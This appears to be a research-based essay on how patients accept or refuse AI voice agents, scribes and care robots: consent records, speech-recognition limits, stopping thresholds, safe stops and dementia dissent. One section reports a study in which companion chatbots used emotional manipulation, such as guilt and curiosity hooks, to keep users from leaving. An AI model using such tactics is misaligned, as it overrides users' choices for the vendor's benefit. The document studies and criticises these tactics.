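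Most patients said a scribe wouldn't change how they behaved at a routine physical, but 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves when discussing mental health, and 41% when discussing sexual health. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients accept a scribe for some kinds of visit and decline it for others.

A short menu can capture these differences:

| What the machine would do | Your options | If you choose a person |
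|---|---|---|
| **Recording:** an app records your visit and drafts the notes | Use it; use it, but pause when I ask; don't use it | Your doctor types the notes and may look at the screen more |
| **Talking to AI:** a computer voice phones you to prepare you for appointments | AI is fine; AI for reminders only; a person | A nurse phones you on weekdays |
| **Decision support:** software studies your scans or records and advises your doctor | Use it; my doctor forms a view before seeing its advice; switch it off where possible | Your doctor may miss something the software would catch, and some safety alerts stay on for everyone |
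| **Physical help:** a robot lifts, washes or feeds you | I'd like the robot; only for the tasks I list; a person | Staff help you, and you may have to wait |

The menu also needs a separate question: "May the company keep your information to improve its product?" A patient should be able to accept the scribe but refuse this use of their information. If the company won't allow that combination, the clinic should say so on the form.

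Patients can also use the menu to ask for a machine. Someone who would rather have a robot wash her, or who wants the AI voice because it speaks her language, can say so and spare staff from guessing. To keep the menu short, a clinic should show each patient only the rows that apply to her. An outpatient with a sore knee doesn't need to decide who would feed her. Every row should also include "ask me each time", because many people who have never encountered a care robot don't know in advance what they would want.

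### Recording a standing refusal

A patient who refused Ana, the voice agent, in March shouldn't have to refuse it again in June. Li and colleagues propose recording in the health record whether the patient accepted, opted out or asked for human-only review, along with the date and the software version. This is a good record of one conversation, but to serve as a standing refusal, it also has to specify what the refusal covers and control what happens next.

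A useful entry in a patient's record might read: "No AI phone calls from any of our clinics. Wants a person to ring, preferably in the morning. Told the receptionist herself, March 3. Reminders by text are fine." Staff should avoid words like "uncooperative", which others across the hospital would see whenever they opened her record. If she gives a reason, staff can add it where it would help the next staff member, but they shouldn't leave a blank that makes a reason seem required.

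A note that only people read won't stop Ana from calling a patient who has refused. If the phone system draws up its call list each night from the next week's appointments, it will miss a refusal recorded only in free text. The record needs a coded field, like the one for drug allergies, that the phone system checks before it dials. When the system finds a refusal, it should move the patient to a nurse's list, not just drop her from the calls. If the system can't read the field, a person should make the call until someone fixes it.

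Other places that treat the patient also need to know about her refusal. A hospital can put it in referral letters and transfer notes, but another hospital may use different software with nowhere to enter it. She should get her own copy, on paper or on her phone, that she can show at the front desk.

Software changes after patients have accepted or refused it. If a scribe that only wrote notes starts suggesting diagnoses, a patient who accepted the old version hasn't accepted the new function, and the clinic should ask her about it. A refusal to be recorded should carry over to any scribe the clinic buys later. If a patient would have accepted the new one, the doctor has only done some extra typing. Refusing decision support carries more risk, because a refusal that made sense when the software was poor could later lead to a missed diagnosis. If a tool has improved a great deal or the patient's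 illness has changed, a clinician should tell her and ask whether she still wants to refuse it.

Reversing a refusal should be as easy as making one. The patient tells any member of staff, who changes the entry while she is there and notes the date. If she takes a call from Ana on a Sunday because nobody else is available, her refusal still stands, and a person should call her the next time. Staff can check once a year that the entry is still right, but asking at every visit would pressure her. Ana shouldn't phone her to ask this.

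### Consent to social robots

People can see most of what a feeding robot does, but much less of what a social robot does when it talks, reacts to touch or keeps someone company. A resident can't tell by looking whether a social robot has a camera, where it sends her words, whether it stores them or whether an employee in another room is choosing its replies. This makes it hard to get informed consent, even from people with full capacity.

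The robot's behavior can also undo the explanation. Staff might tell a resident on Monday that the robot has no feelings, and she might understand. But if it then greets her by name every morning and says it missed her, it repeatedly contradicts what staff told her. She also can't know on Monday how attached she will be by spring, when the home's contract runs out and someone takes the robot away.

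Robert and Linda Sparrow went further and argued that it is unethical to try to replace real social contact with a robot's imitation of it. If a robot comforts people only because they misunderstand it, telling them the truth so that they can consent would remove the comfort. But people don't always need to misunderstand a robot to be comforted by it. Adults cry at films without believing that the actors are in danger, and a resident may enjoy stroking the robotic seal Paro while knowing that it is a machine.

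A patient deciding whether to accept a robot needs the facts that might change her mind: whether it records, who can listen, whether a person ever controls it, and whether she will get fewer visits because of it. She doesn't need to understand how it works, any more than a surgical patient needs to understand how an anesthetic does. Staff can show her some of these facts, for example by putting the camera's picture on a tablet and then switching the camera off in front of her. They should ask her again after a day, a week and a month whether she wants the robot, since she will have more experience to draw on each time. If she shares a room, her roommate needs the same explanation, because a robot that can hear the patient can also hear her roommate.

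### When a yes means little

A patient may understand a machine perfectly and still have no real choice about using it. Some clinics use careful wording to offer an option that doesn't exist. If a nurse asks "Would you like the robot to help you up?" and the only alternative is to stay in bed until the afternoon, a patient who says yes is mostly agreeing to get up. The nurse should tell her how long she would have to wait before she answers. If the hospital can't supply a person at all, asking for consent is misleading. It is more honest to tell her there is no alternative and record her objection.

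Staff can also undermine a patient's choice by how they react to a refusal. A patient who declines an AI scribe and hears her doctor sigh may well say yes next time to avoid annoying the doctor. People who depend on the same carers every day have more to lose, because an annoyed aide might answer their call bell more slowly, or they might fear that one would. Staff should therefore reply to a refusal briefly and cheerfully, with something like "Fine, I'll type". Managers should give them enough time to mean it, since a doctor with 12 minutes per patient and a target for scribe use will find it hard to sound pleased.

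## Recognizing a stated refusal and stopping

A doctor who hears "I'd rather you didn't record this" can switch the app off at once. When a patient refuses a machine with no staff present, software has to recognize the refusal in her speech and stop the machine, and it can fail at several points.

Suppose Ana, the AI voice that phones patients before appointments, is halfway through the fasting instructions when a woman says "Get me a nurse." The system has to pick up the patient's voice while Ana is still talking, work out when the patient has finished, turn the sound into text and classify the text as a refusal. (Some newer systems skip the conversion to text, but they still have to tell a refusal from an answer.) A rule can end Ana's part of the call and bring in a person only after the system has recognized the refusal. If each of the four steps works 95% of the time and the failures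 are independent, all four work about 81% of the time, so Ana would carry on after nearly one refusal in five.

### Clear, indirect and ambiguous refusals

A clear refusal rejects the machine outright or asks for a person, as in "Take this thing away" or "Get me a nurse". A fixed rule based on a list of such phrases should make the machine stop at once, without asking a question or estimating whether the patient meant it. Anyone can read the list and test whether a software update has broken the rule, which is much harder with a system that judges each remark case by case.

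Phrase lists can also be fairly accurate. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) searched chatbot conversations for 60 common goodbye expressions, including abbreviations and misspellings, and a manual check of a sample confirmed that the search worked well. But only about 12% to 23% of the conversations in the three datasets contained a goodbye, so most people apparently left without one. A phone system should therefore treat hanging up as a possible refusal too, and have a person follow it up.

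For a robot that is touching someone, the list should include the word "stop" in any sentence. If a washing robot halts because a patient says the bus doesn't stop here any more, the wash is delayed by only a few seconds.

Indirect refusals are often polite. A patient who asks "Are you a real person?" or says "My daughter usually does this with me" may be asking for a person. In interviews about a robot that would accompany nursing home residents to therapy, one resident even wanted to walk back alone so as not to "burden" the robot too much. Software that looks only for negative words would miss all of these.

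An ambiguous refusal, such as "No, I don't want this", could be about something other than the machine. The system may ask one clarifying question, and it should pause what it was doing while it asks. "Would you like a person instead?" works well because the patient can answer it in a word. The system should avoid asking "Are you sure?", since the patient would then have to defend her answer.

The software should ask the patient no more than one question. A second would start to feel like pressure, and if the software couldn't interpret her first two answers, it probably won't do better with a third. It should stop unless she clearly agrees to continue. If her record contains a standing refusal that covers this use, the software shouldn't ask at all, because she has already answered.

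| What the patient says | Type | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Get me a nurse" | Clear | Stop at once and call a person |
| "Stop", while a robot is washing her | Clear | Stop moving at once, move clear of her and call a person |
| "Are you a real person?" | Indirect | Tell her it is AI and offer a person |
| "My daughter usually does this with me" | Indirect | Pause and ask whether she would like to wait for her daughter or another person |
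| "No, I don't want this" | Ambiguous | Pause and ask once whether she would like a person instead |
| "Not now" | Ambiguous | Stop, and ask once whether a person should call later |

### Speech that software gets wrong

All of this depends on the software getting her words right. Researchers usually measure this by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person spoke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) reports that commercial systems now achieve rates below 5% for typical speech, but many patients don't have typical speech.

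Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech recognition systems on recordings of people with dysarthria, slurred or hard-to-follow speech caused by conditions that affect muscle control, such as cerebral palsy or stroke. The best systems got 1% to 2% of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but every system got more than 51% wrong for severe dysarthria. With default settings, the systems that used large language models did no better on severe cases, though they might have been expected to guess missing words from context. Telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its errors from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it stopped switching into other languages.

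The recordings came from only eight people, four of them with severe dysarthria, so the exact percentages could easily differ in another group. The speakers also wore headset microphones, which pick up much less noise than a microphone across a hospital room. Newer systems may do better, but they would have to improve enormously before a patient with severe dysarthria could rely on them to recognize a refusal of care from a robot.

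Dementia also makes speech harder to transcribe. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) used two versions of the speech recognition program Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. After adjusting for age, education and other differences, they found about 14 more errors per 100 words for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition. The larger version narrowed the gap. Transcripts for people with mild cognitive impairment were no less accurate than those for people with normal cognition.

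These results probably understate the problem in care homes. Cohn and colleagues left out four people with severe impairment who had struggled to read the commands aloud. Even the larger version of Whisper they used was small enough to run on a laptop. Errors were more common with quieter speech and changes in voice quality, and a frightened resident may well speak quietly. Cohn and colleagues also point out that voice systems often allow a fixed time for an answer. If a man says "I don't want" and then searches for the next word, the machine may start talking again before he finds it.

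Age alone can make speech recognition less accurate. *WildElder* (2025), which presents a collection of older people's speech in Chinese, reports fairly stable results from ages 70 to 85 and much worse ones after that. The model got about 10.4% of characters wrong for women and 16.9% for men. The benchmarks *Back to Basics* (2026) and *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) also report that current systems still have trouble with older speakers of English and Chinese.

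*Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues, 2025) tested speech recognition on recordings of older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot. General multilingual models outperformed models tuned for older Dutch speakers, so a hospital may not need special software for each group of patients. The models still made many errors on some recordings.

Cohn and colleagues cite older studies that found more errors for people speaking a second language, people with some regional accents, and speakers of African American English than for white speakers of "mainstream" English. For a patient with both a strong accent and slurred speech after a stroke, the difficulties presumably add up.

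A word error rate doesn't measure how often software misses a refusal. Software that turns "I don't want the robot" into "I want the robot" gets only one word in five wrong but reverses the meaning. It could also get half the words wrong in a long complaint and still recognize "nurse". Alsayegh and Masood excluded single-word commands, so their study doesn't directly measure how often software recognizes "stop". A guess based on their results for longer phrases is that it would miss the word about half the time for someone with severe dysarthria. If so, repeating it may not help much, because the software is likely to make the same mistake with the same voice.

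Patients need a way to refuse any machine that touches or talks to them without relying on speech recognition. On the phone, this can be a key that always connects them to a person. A robot can have a large button on a cable, within reach of the patient's better hand, or a camera that recognizes a gesture she has chosen. The button should act directly on the robot's motion controls, because if its signal passed through the software that interprets her speech, one fault could disable both.

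A patient who slides down the bed may no longer reach the stop button, and one with a tremor may press it by accident. Staff should offer at least two ways to stop the robot and test them with the patient before it first touches her. They should repeat the test when her condition changes, because she may no longer be able to use a method that worked before.

Speech software can also adapt to one person's voice, as Cohn and colleagues recommend. This could help a patient who likes her robot and wants to control it by speaking. It makes less sense for a patient who doesn't want machines around her, since she would have to record training samples for the machine just to refuse it.

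### When to stop if the system isn't sure

Even after a clarifying question, the system may be unsure whether the patient has refused. It may then continue when she has refused (a missed refusal) or stop when she hasn't (a false withdrawal). How sure it should be before stopping depends on how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that she has refused, given everything the system has picked up. Let C_missed be the cost of a missed refusal and C_false the cost of a false withdrawal, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system carries on, its expected cost is p × C_missed. If it stops, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. So it should stop when

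p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If missing a refusal is nine times as bad as stopping when the patient has not refused, the system should stop when the chance of refusal is above 10%. With the two harms set at 9 and 1, a 20% chance of refusal gives an expected harm of 1.8 for continuing and 0.8 for stopping, so the system should stop. At a 5% chance, the expected harm is 0.45 for continuing and 0.95 for stopping, so it should continue.

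A threshold of 0.1 is reasonable even though most of the stops just above it will be mistakes. If ten patients each have a 10% chance of having refused, stopping for all of them causes about nine false withdrawals, which together are as bad as the one missed refusal it prevents.

The same arithmetic shows when a clarifying question is worthwhile. Suppose the interruption counts as a harm of 0.3 and the patient's answer always settles the matter. If wrongly stopping counts as 1 and wrongly carrying on as 9, asking has a lower expected harm than carrying on when p is above about 0.03, and a lower expected harm than stopping when p is below 0.7. The system should therefore ask between those values and stop without asking above 0.7. If it is still unsure after asking, it goes back to the threshold of 0.1. If the software handles a patient's speech badly, her answer may settle nothing, and it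 would be better to skip the question and fetch a person.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. When the software estimates a 10% chance of refusal, about one in ten of those patients should turn out to have refused. Software trained mostly on younger voices might give this patient's mumbled sentence a 2% chance of being a refusal when the true chance is 30%. With a threshold of 10%, it would carry on. Lowering the threshold to 1% would make it stop for her, but also for many other patients who haven't refused. This is another reason to keep the button and the fixed rule for clear refusals, because neither depends on the estimate.

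### Who sets the costs

The formula can't determine how much worse a missed refusal is. Somebody has to decide that, and the people who might do so have different interests.

A company that sells voice agents may advertise its containment rate, the share of conversations the system finishes without passing the person to a human. Every withdrawal lowers that rate, even a correct one. If the company treats a missed refusal and an unnecessary withdrawal as equally bad, the threshold rises to 0.5, and a patient with a 40% chance of having refused stays on the line with Ana. Hospital managers also have a reason to avoid withdrawals, because each one takes up a nurse's time. A missed refusal mostly harms the patient, who usually has no part in choosing the threshold.

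Hospitals should therefore decide with patients and frontline staff how to weigh unnecessary stops against missed refusals, publish the resulting threshold, and forbid the supplier to change it without permission. The hospital can ask a panel how many unnecessary stops its members would accept to prevent one missed refusal, so they don't need to discuss probabilities. An answer of nine gives a threshold of 0.1, and an answer of 19 gives 0.05.

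The answer should depend on the task. For a call about parking, the panel might accept four unnecessary stops, which gives a threshold of 0.2. For a robot that washes people, the panel might accept 99, which gives a threshold of 0.01, because being washed by a robot against her will may distress a patient for days, whereas an unnecessary stop means she waits a few minutes with a towel over her.

False withdrawals also affect patients who really have refused. If one nurse covers all of a ward's withdrawals and each takes ten minutes, she can handle six an hour. If a very low threshold produces eight an hour, a queue builds up, and someone who clearly asked for a person waits behind people who didn't. The hospital can add staff or raise the threshold, but it should be open about which it has chosen.

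Patients could also adjust the threshold for themselves. A man who swears constantly and enjoys arguing with the feeding robot may not want it to retreat each time, while a woman who finds it hard to say no might want it to stop at the slightest hint of reluctance. No setting should disable the button or the clear phrases, since even the man who enjoys arguing may be serious the next time he says "stop."

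### How much persuasion is fair

A system that correctly recognizes a refusal might still try to talk the patient out of it. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Vivienne Jia Zhong and Theresa Schmiedel studied how far a robot should go to change a patient's mind. The robot would find nursing home residents, remind them of a therapy session, walk with them to the therapy room and hand them over to the therapist. Zhong and Schmiedel recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders, and held individual interviews and two focus groups.

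Every group wanted the robot to respect a resident who refused to go to therapy. Every group except the residents, the people the robot would be persuading, also wanted it to motivate her first. One relative said, "It should motivate but not decide." Only five residents took part, so their not asking for this is weak evidence that residents in general would object to some encouragement.

One therapist said that staff always try to motivate residents at least twice, but doubted that a robot could tell whether a resident was still undecided or could not be persuaded. This is a good reason to leave any second attempt to a human. Caregivers and therapists wanted the robot to notify them of changes, and therapists also wanted to know when a resident refuses. So the robot can mention the benefit of the session once, accept a refusal and tell the therapist, who can decide whether to visit the resident.

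Participants were less sure what information the robot should use to motivate her. A few would let it mention her progress in therapy, while one caregiver warned against misusing health information in this way. The relatives didn't want it to have family information at all. Reminding a woman that she walked 20 meters last week gives her a relevant reason to go, but telling her that her late husband would want her to keep walking is manipulative, especially coming from a robot that never knew him.

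The residents in these scenarios refuse therapy, not the robot. Encouraging them is easier to justify because missing therapy may harm them. If a resident will go to therapy but wants a person to walk with her, she loses little or nothing by refusing the robot. There is no medical reason to change her mind, so the robot shouldn't try. It can tell her, once, something true that would help her decide, such as "A nurse can be here in 20 minutes", but not "Most people enjoy walking with me", which wouldn't help.

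Commercial companion apps can pressure users to stay when the company benefits from keeping them talking. De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something interesting to come, or describing the companion grabbing the user's arm. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no manipulative replies.

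One experiment tested whether these replies keep people in the conversation. In it, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, chose a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random, one neutral and five manipulative. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. People who got the neutral reply stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. People who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one, but the increase was smaller.

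Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In 75.4% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% contained a polite response. So a patient who keeps talking after she has refused may only be trying to leave politely, and a system that counts her extra messages as renewed consent would be badly wrong.

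A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't seem to need a long relationship. In another, 1,137 people who read an exchange rated the message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't significantly increase their intention to give up the app or criticize it to others. A hospital that waits for complaints would therefore probably miss the most effective tactic.

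These were healthy adults in a paid study, and a clinic has less reason to keep callers talking than the maker of a companion app does. But a company that wants a high containment rate has a similar reason to delay the transfer to a person, and a medical version of the tactic would sound harmless: "Before I get the nurse, can I just ask about your medications?" Once a patient has clearly refused, the system should ask only what is needed to transfer her safely to a person.

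### Stopping without causing harm

Stopping at once isn't always safe. If a woman says "Stop" when a robot has lifted her halfway out of bed, letting go would drop her and freezing would leave her hanging in the air. The robot has to reach a safe state first, and which state is safe depends on how far the lift has gone.

If the robot hasn't touched her yet, it should back away. If its arms are under her but the bed still carries her weight, it should slide them out slowly. If she is in the air, it should lower her to the nearest safe surface, usually the bed she has just left. It should continue to the shower chair only if the chair is nearer. It should also tell her briefly what it is doing ("I'm putting you back on the bed"), because if it keeps moving after she says "stop", it looks to her as if it is ignoring her.

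Other robots need different safe states. A feeding robot should move the fork away from the resident's face. A washing robot should pull back and leave the resident covered and warm, and someone may have to come quickly if there is still soap in the resident's eyes. A robot that supports people while they walk should stand still, since a resident leaning on it could fall if it rolled away. A therapist in Zhong and Schmiedel's study said that people very often stop on the way and feel dizzy.

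Developers have to work out these states in advance for every stage of a task, including what happens if the power fails. They should also set a time limit for reaching one. If lowering a patient takes 15 seconds, a robot that is still holding her after a minute has a fault and should sound an alarm.

Conversations can have safe states too. Suppose a man tells a hospital's chatbot that he has taken an overdose, then writes "I don't want to talk to a bot." The chatbot should immediately alert a person, tell the man that it has done so, give him the emergency number and keep the conversation open until that person takes over. Closing the conversation would comply with his words but leave him alone in danger.

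In the meantime, it should drop everything that doesn't serve his safety, such as intake questions, and it shouldn't try to act as his therapist. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small percentage of people told companion chatbots about a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or even potentially harmful replies. That work concerns companion apps rather than hospital systems, but it is a good reason to keep the wait for a human as short as possible.

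Although keeping the conversation open in this way could look like the tactics of the companion apps, the chatbot is fetching the person he asked for, and it doesn't stop him from leaving or make him feel guilty about it. If he does leave, staff still need to know at once that he is at risk. The exception should apply only when ending the conversation would itself leave someone in danger. With a broader exception, a company could classify every sad remark as an emergency and keep people talking.

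### The safety standard for care robots

The main international standard for these robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. The 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) confirmed it in 2020 and still listed it as current in June 2026.

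A second edition of ISO 13482 will replace the first, or may already have done so. In June, the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. A webinar notice from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to an updated "EN ISO 13482:2026". A hospital buying a robot should check ISO's catalogue and write the edition it wants into the contract.

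Both editions exclude medical uses, so a lifting robot sold as a medical device has to meet other standards. The 2014 edition's safety principles can still be useful for such robots, according to the Slovenian version, SIST's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014).

The 2014 edition's section on stopping refers to IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, which distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt and keeps the power on. If a patient is in midair, a category 0 stop is safe only if the brakes hold her, and the robot can't lower her afterwards without power or a manual release. If a patient refuses during a lift, the robot should therefore keep the power on and move in a controlled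 way to a safe state.

A patient being lifted by a robot may need an emergency stop in case it malfunctions and starts to crush her arm. If she has to use the same button to refuse the lift, she could be left hanging until staff arrive. It seems better to give her a "put me down" control and a separate emergency stop, with staff close enough to lower her by hand. Some patients will mix up the two controls, so staff should practice with each patient while she is still on the bed.

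A 2024 draft of the second edition lists sections on power failure, moving a robot in an emergency, and restart interlocks, which keep a machine from restarting unexpectedly (ISO). Interlocks matter here because a robot that stops when a patient says no but resumes by itself a minute later has not honored the refusal.

A robot that meets the standard may still not respond to a refusal. It may stop whenever it detects an obstacle but have no way of recognizing "I want a nurse". Before buying a lifting robot, a hospital should ask the supplier to demonstrate it with a weighted dummy. Someone should say "stop" at each stage of the lift, in a quiet voice and with a television on, while the buyers watch where the dummy ends up.

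## Recognizing refusal in people who cannot say it

Programming a robot to stop when a patient says "stop" doesn't help patients who cannot say it. Many people with late-stage dementia have lost most of their speech, and some people with severe learning disabilities or brain injuries never speak. They can still refuse through their actions, but someone has to notice and interpret those actions.

Some dissent is easy to read, as when a resident turns her head away, pulls back her hand, pushes the robot off her lap or gets up and leaves. Silence is harder to read, because a resident who goes still and looks at the floor could be frightened, bored, in pain or half asleep. And someone in a wheelchair with the brakes on can't leave, so staff can't tell from her staying whether she accepts the robot.

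*Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (Hung, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Mr. Lee, a Canadian care home resident with advanced dementia. He couldn't sign a consent form and had no family to sign for him. A care aide noticed that he smiled and leaned forward when other residents played with Lovot, a robot on wheels that seeks people out and responds to hugs. The aide argued that he should have a turn. During his sessions, staff and a researcher watched for signs of withdrawing or turning away, and for laughter and reaching out.

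They could read those signs because the aide knew him. A man who has turned his head to the left ever since his stroke isn't rejecting whatever is on his right. But if a woman who hugs everyone keeps her arms folded when the robot comes in, she may well be refusing it.

### When dissent overrides a proxy's consent

Medical research has a clearer rule about dissent than ordinary care does. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, covers people who can't give valid consent but can still show agreement, or assent. Researchers must seek their assent as well as a representative's consent, and should respect their dissent even if the representative has consented and the study has begun.

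Researchers have to keep checking whether people still agree to take part. In *Playfulness and disruptions*, Felding, Teupen and colleagues (2025) studied robotic cats and dogs in a Danish nursing home for people with dementia. They got written consent from 11 residents or their families, and the fieldworker also looked for signs of agreement each time she met a resident. Nobody withdrew explicitly, but on days when residents seemed busy or uninterested, she kept her distance and collected no data.

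In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes much the same rule law. In the research it covers, nobody may do anything to a person without capacity if he appears to object to it, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise". The only exception is for something intended to protect him from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. If he indicates in any way that he wants to leave, the researchers must withdraw him from the study without delay, even if he doesn't understand it.

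The Act gives objections less weight in everyday care, where a person's best interests can outweigh his wishes, but it sets a stricter test for staff who use force. A carer who uses force to do something that a person resists is restraining him, and must reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to him. The force must also be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. If a robot goes on washing a man who is pushing it away, whoever started it has probably restrained him. That will be hard to defend as necessary when a nurse could have washed him by hand without a struggle.

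Hospitals and care homes should apply the stricter research rule to machine care. The rule can be strict in research because participants don't need the study. A resident likewise seldom needs the machine if a person can do the same task, so her dissent should end the robot's part. If she also pushes away the nurse who takes over, she is probably refusing the wash itself, and staff must again decide what is in her best interests.

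### A scale for resistance to care

Staff who want something more systematic than intuition can use the Resistiveness to Care Scale, which Mahoney and colleagues published in 1999 for people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. It has 13 items:

- turning away, pulling away, pushing away, and pushing and pulling
- grabbing an object or grabbing a person
- pressing the arms or legs tightly against the body
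- clenching the mouth
- saying no, crying, threatening, and screaming or yelling
- hitting or kicking

An observer rates how long each behavior lasts and how intense it is. Two aides may disagree about whether a resident "minded" the robot but can still agree on whether she pulled away.

Mahoney and colleagues designed the scale for care given by humans, such as bathing, so a high score could mean that a resident hates the robot or that she hates baths. Staff can find out which by also scoring her while a nurse does the same task. The scale also has no item for going limp or falling silent. A resident who struggles for a minute and then gives up scores lower than one who fights throughout, although she may be just as unhappy.

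Pain can also look like refusal. PAINAD, a common scale for pain in advanced dementia, counts pulling or pushing away as a sign of pain. A woman with a sore shoulder may push away a robot arm for the same reason she pushes away a nurse's. Staff should stop the machine and check for pain before concluding that she objects to the machine itself.

Trying to lower the total score is risky, because a sedative might lower it without making the robot any more welcome to the patient. The scale is more useful here as a checklist, where a single clear item is enough reason to pause.

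### What happened in care homes

In a trial published in 2017, Moyle and colleagues tested the robotic seal Paro with 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to Paro, to the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or to usual care. Residents with a seal had it for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. In video recordings, residents with the working Paro looked at it and talked to it more than those with the switched-off one, and they were less agitated than residents who had usual care. However, a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups.

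Average results like these can't show how many residents pushed the seal away. If half of them adore it and half want it gone, the average will suggest mild interest. Felding and colleagues note that the trial, and a later study reflecting on it, found big differences between residents and in the same resident over time.

Ethnographers, who watch daily life for long periods, recorded individual refusals in much more detail. *The Woman with the Dog* (Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) draws on the same five months in the Danish home. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (Persson, Thunman and colleagues, 2024) is based on about 100 hours in five Swedish dementia homes that used similar robot cats and dogs. *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives* (Ahlin and Mann, 2025) follows a Paro called Stella in an Austrian dialysis unit. Stella's only regular user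 was a 75-year-old woman without dementia.

| Where | How the refusal appeared | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Persson and colleagues | A man said a robot cat could scare anyone | Care workers laughed, saw that he wasn't laughing and took the cat away |
| Sweden, Persson and colleagues | Residents hushed a barking robot dog | Staff removed it |
| Sweden, Persson and colleagues | A woman worried that a meowing cat was hungry or in pain | Staff turned off the sound, and she enjoyed stroking it |
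| Denmark, Felding and colleagues | A woman with a cat allergy yelled that the robot cat itched | The researcher took it off her at once |
| Denmark, Felding and colleagues | A man got angry at the constant meowing | The researcher muted the cat |
| Denmark, Felding and colleagues | A man who had been playing with the cat told it to get lost and gestured it away | The researcher moved it a little away |
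| Denmark, Felding and colleagues | A woman at the same table asked the researcher to make the cat shut up | The researcher apologized but carried on, because the man was enjoying it |
| Austria, Ahlin and Mann | A patient who loved the seal sent word that she no longer wanted it | Staff accepted this without discussing it |

Several of these people were rejecting the noise and not the whole robot. Muting it was a sensible first step, provided someone checked whether the resident was happier afterwards. For *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues interviewed 93 staff at 13 Swedish nursing homes and found that some had switched robots off altogether. One resident praised her switched-off robot cat for being so calm, and kept a bowl of food for it.

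The woman with the allergy had already refused once, telling the researcher that she couldn't hold the cat because cats made her ill. The researcher explained that it was mechanical, added that she was allergic to cats herself, and offered it again. The woman agreed to try it and was soon yelling. The explanation was true and kindly meant, but it didn't change what the woman felt when the cat was in her lap. When someone with dementia gives a mistaken reason for refusing, staff can correct the mistake, but they should be slow to assume that the person no longer objects.

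A friendly manner can also hide a refusal. Persson and colleagues describe a man who called the robot cat kind and pretty but wouldn't touch it, in case he lifted it wrong. He said care workers often told him he could have it, "But no no no." The researchers class this as a positive encounter, and emotionally it was. But an observer counting his smiles would have recorded that he accepted the robot, although he had been turning it down for some time.

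In one home in the study by Redmalm and colleagues, staff gently tossed robot cats into residents' laps so that the cats seemed to be looking for company, and found that this worked well. But a resident has no chance to refuse before the robot lands on her, and if her arms are weak, she may not be able to remove it.

Both Swedish papers tell a second-hand story of a woman who noticed that a robot cat's ears felt like plastic. She suggested taking it to a vet, then realized what it was and asked why the care worker was tricking her. In one version the worker had told her at the start that it was a robot, and in the other had handed it over as if it were alive. In both, she had enjoyed it while believing it was a real cat, so her earlier pleasure was poor evidence that she accepted a robot.

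Robots sometimes go unused because of staff concerns rather than residents' refusal, so a home that looks only at how often its robots are used will learn more about its staff than about its residents. When the fieldworker arrived at the Danish home, she found the robots in residents' closets, an attic and a locked office. One Paro had stopped working after someone put it in a washing machine, and staff worried about what might happen to the others if they left them out. In Austria, nurses had to swab a patient for resistant bacteria, wait for the result and disinfect the robot seal before she could hold it. The head nurse said she couldn't stand it.

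The Austrian patient's refusal had more to do with other people's reactions than with the seal. The patients in the other beds had been shaking their heads at her, and a doctor later recalled that her new boyfriend had told her she wasn't a baby anymore. Staff were right to take the seal away when she asked. They could also have asked her in private whether she wanted it when nobody else was watching, though privacy is difficult in a room with four beds.

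### Who is missing from the studies

Studies of care robots tend to overstate how many residents accept them, because people who refuse early often don't appear in the results. *A Scoping Review Using the Almere Model* (Felding, Koh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 studies of how well people in nursing homes accepted social robots, and included only studies in which people had interacted with one. This was reasonable, because opinions about a robot people have never encountered aren't very useful, but a resident who waved the robot away at the door had no interaction to report.

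Researchers have also tended to leave out people with dementia, partly because consent is hard to get. Sixteen of the 26 studies focused on them, but one British comparison of several robot pets recruited only residents who had the capacity to consent. The studies most often covered whether people found a robot useful, easy to use or enjoyable, and seldom whether they trusted it or intended to keep using it.

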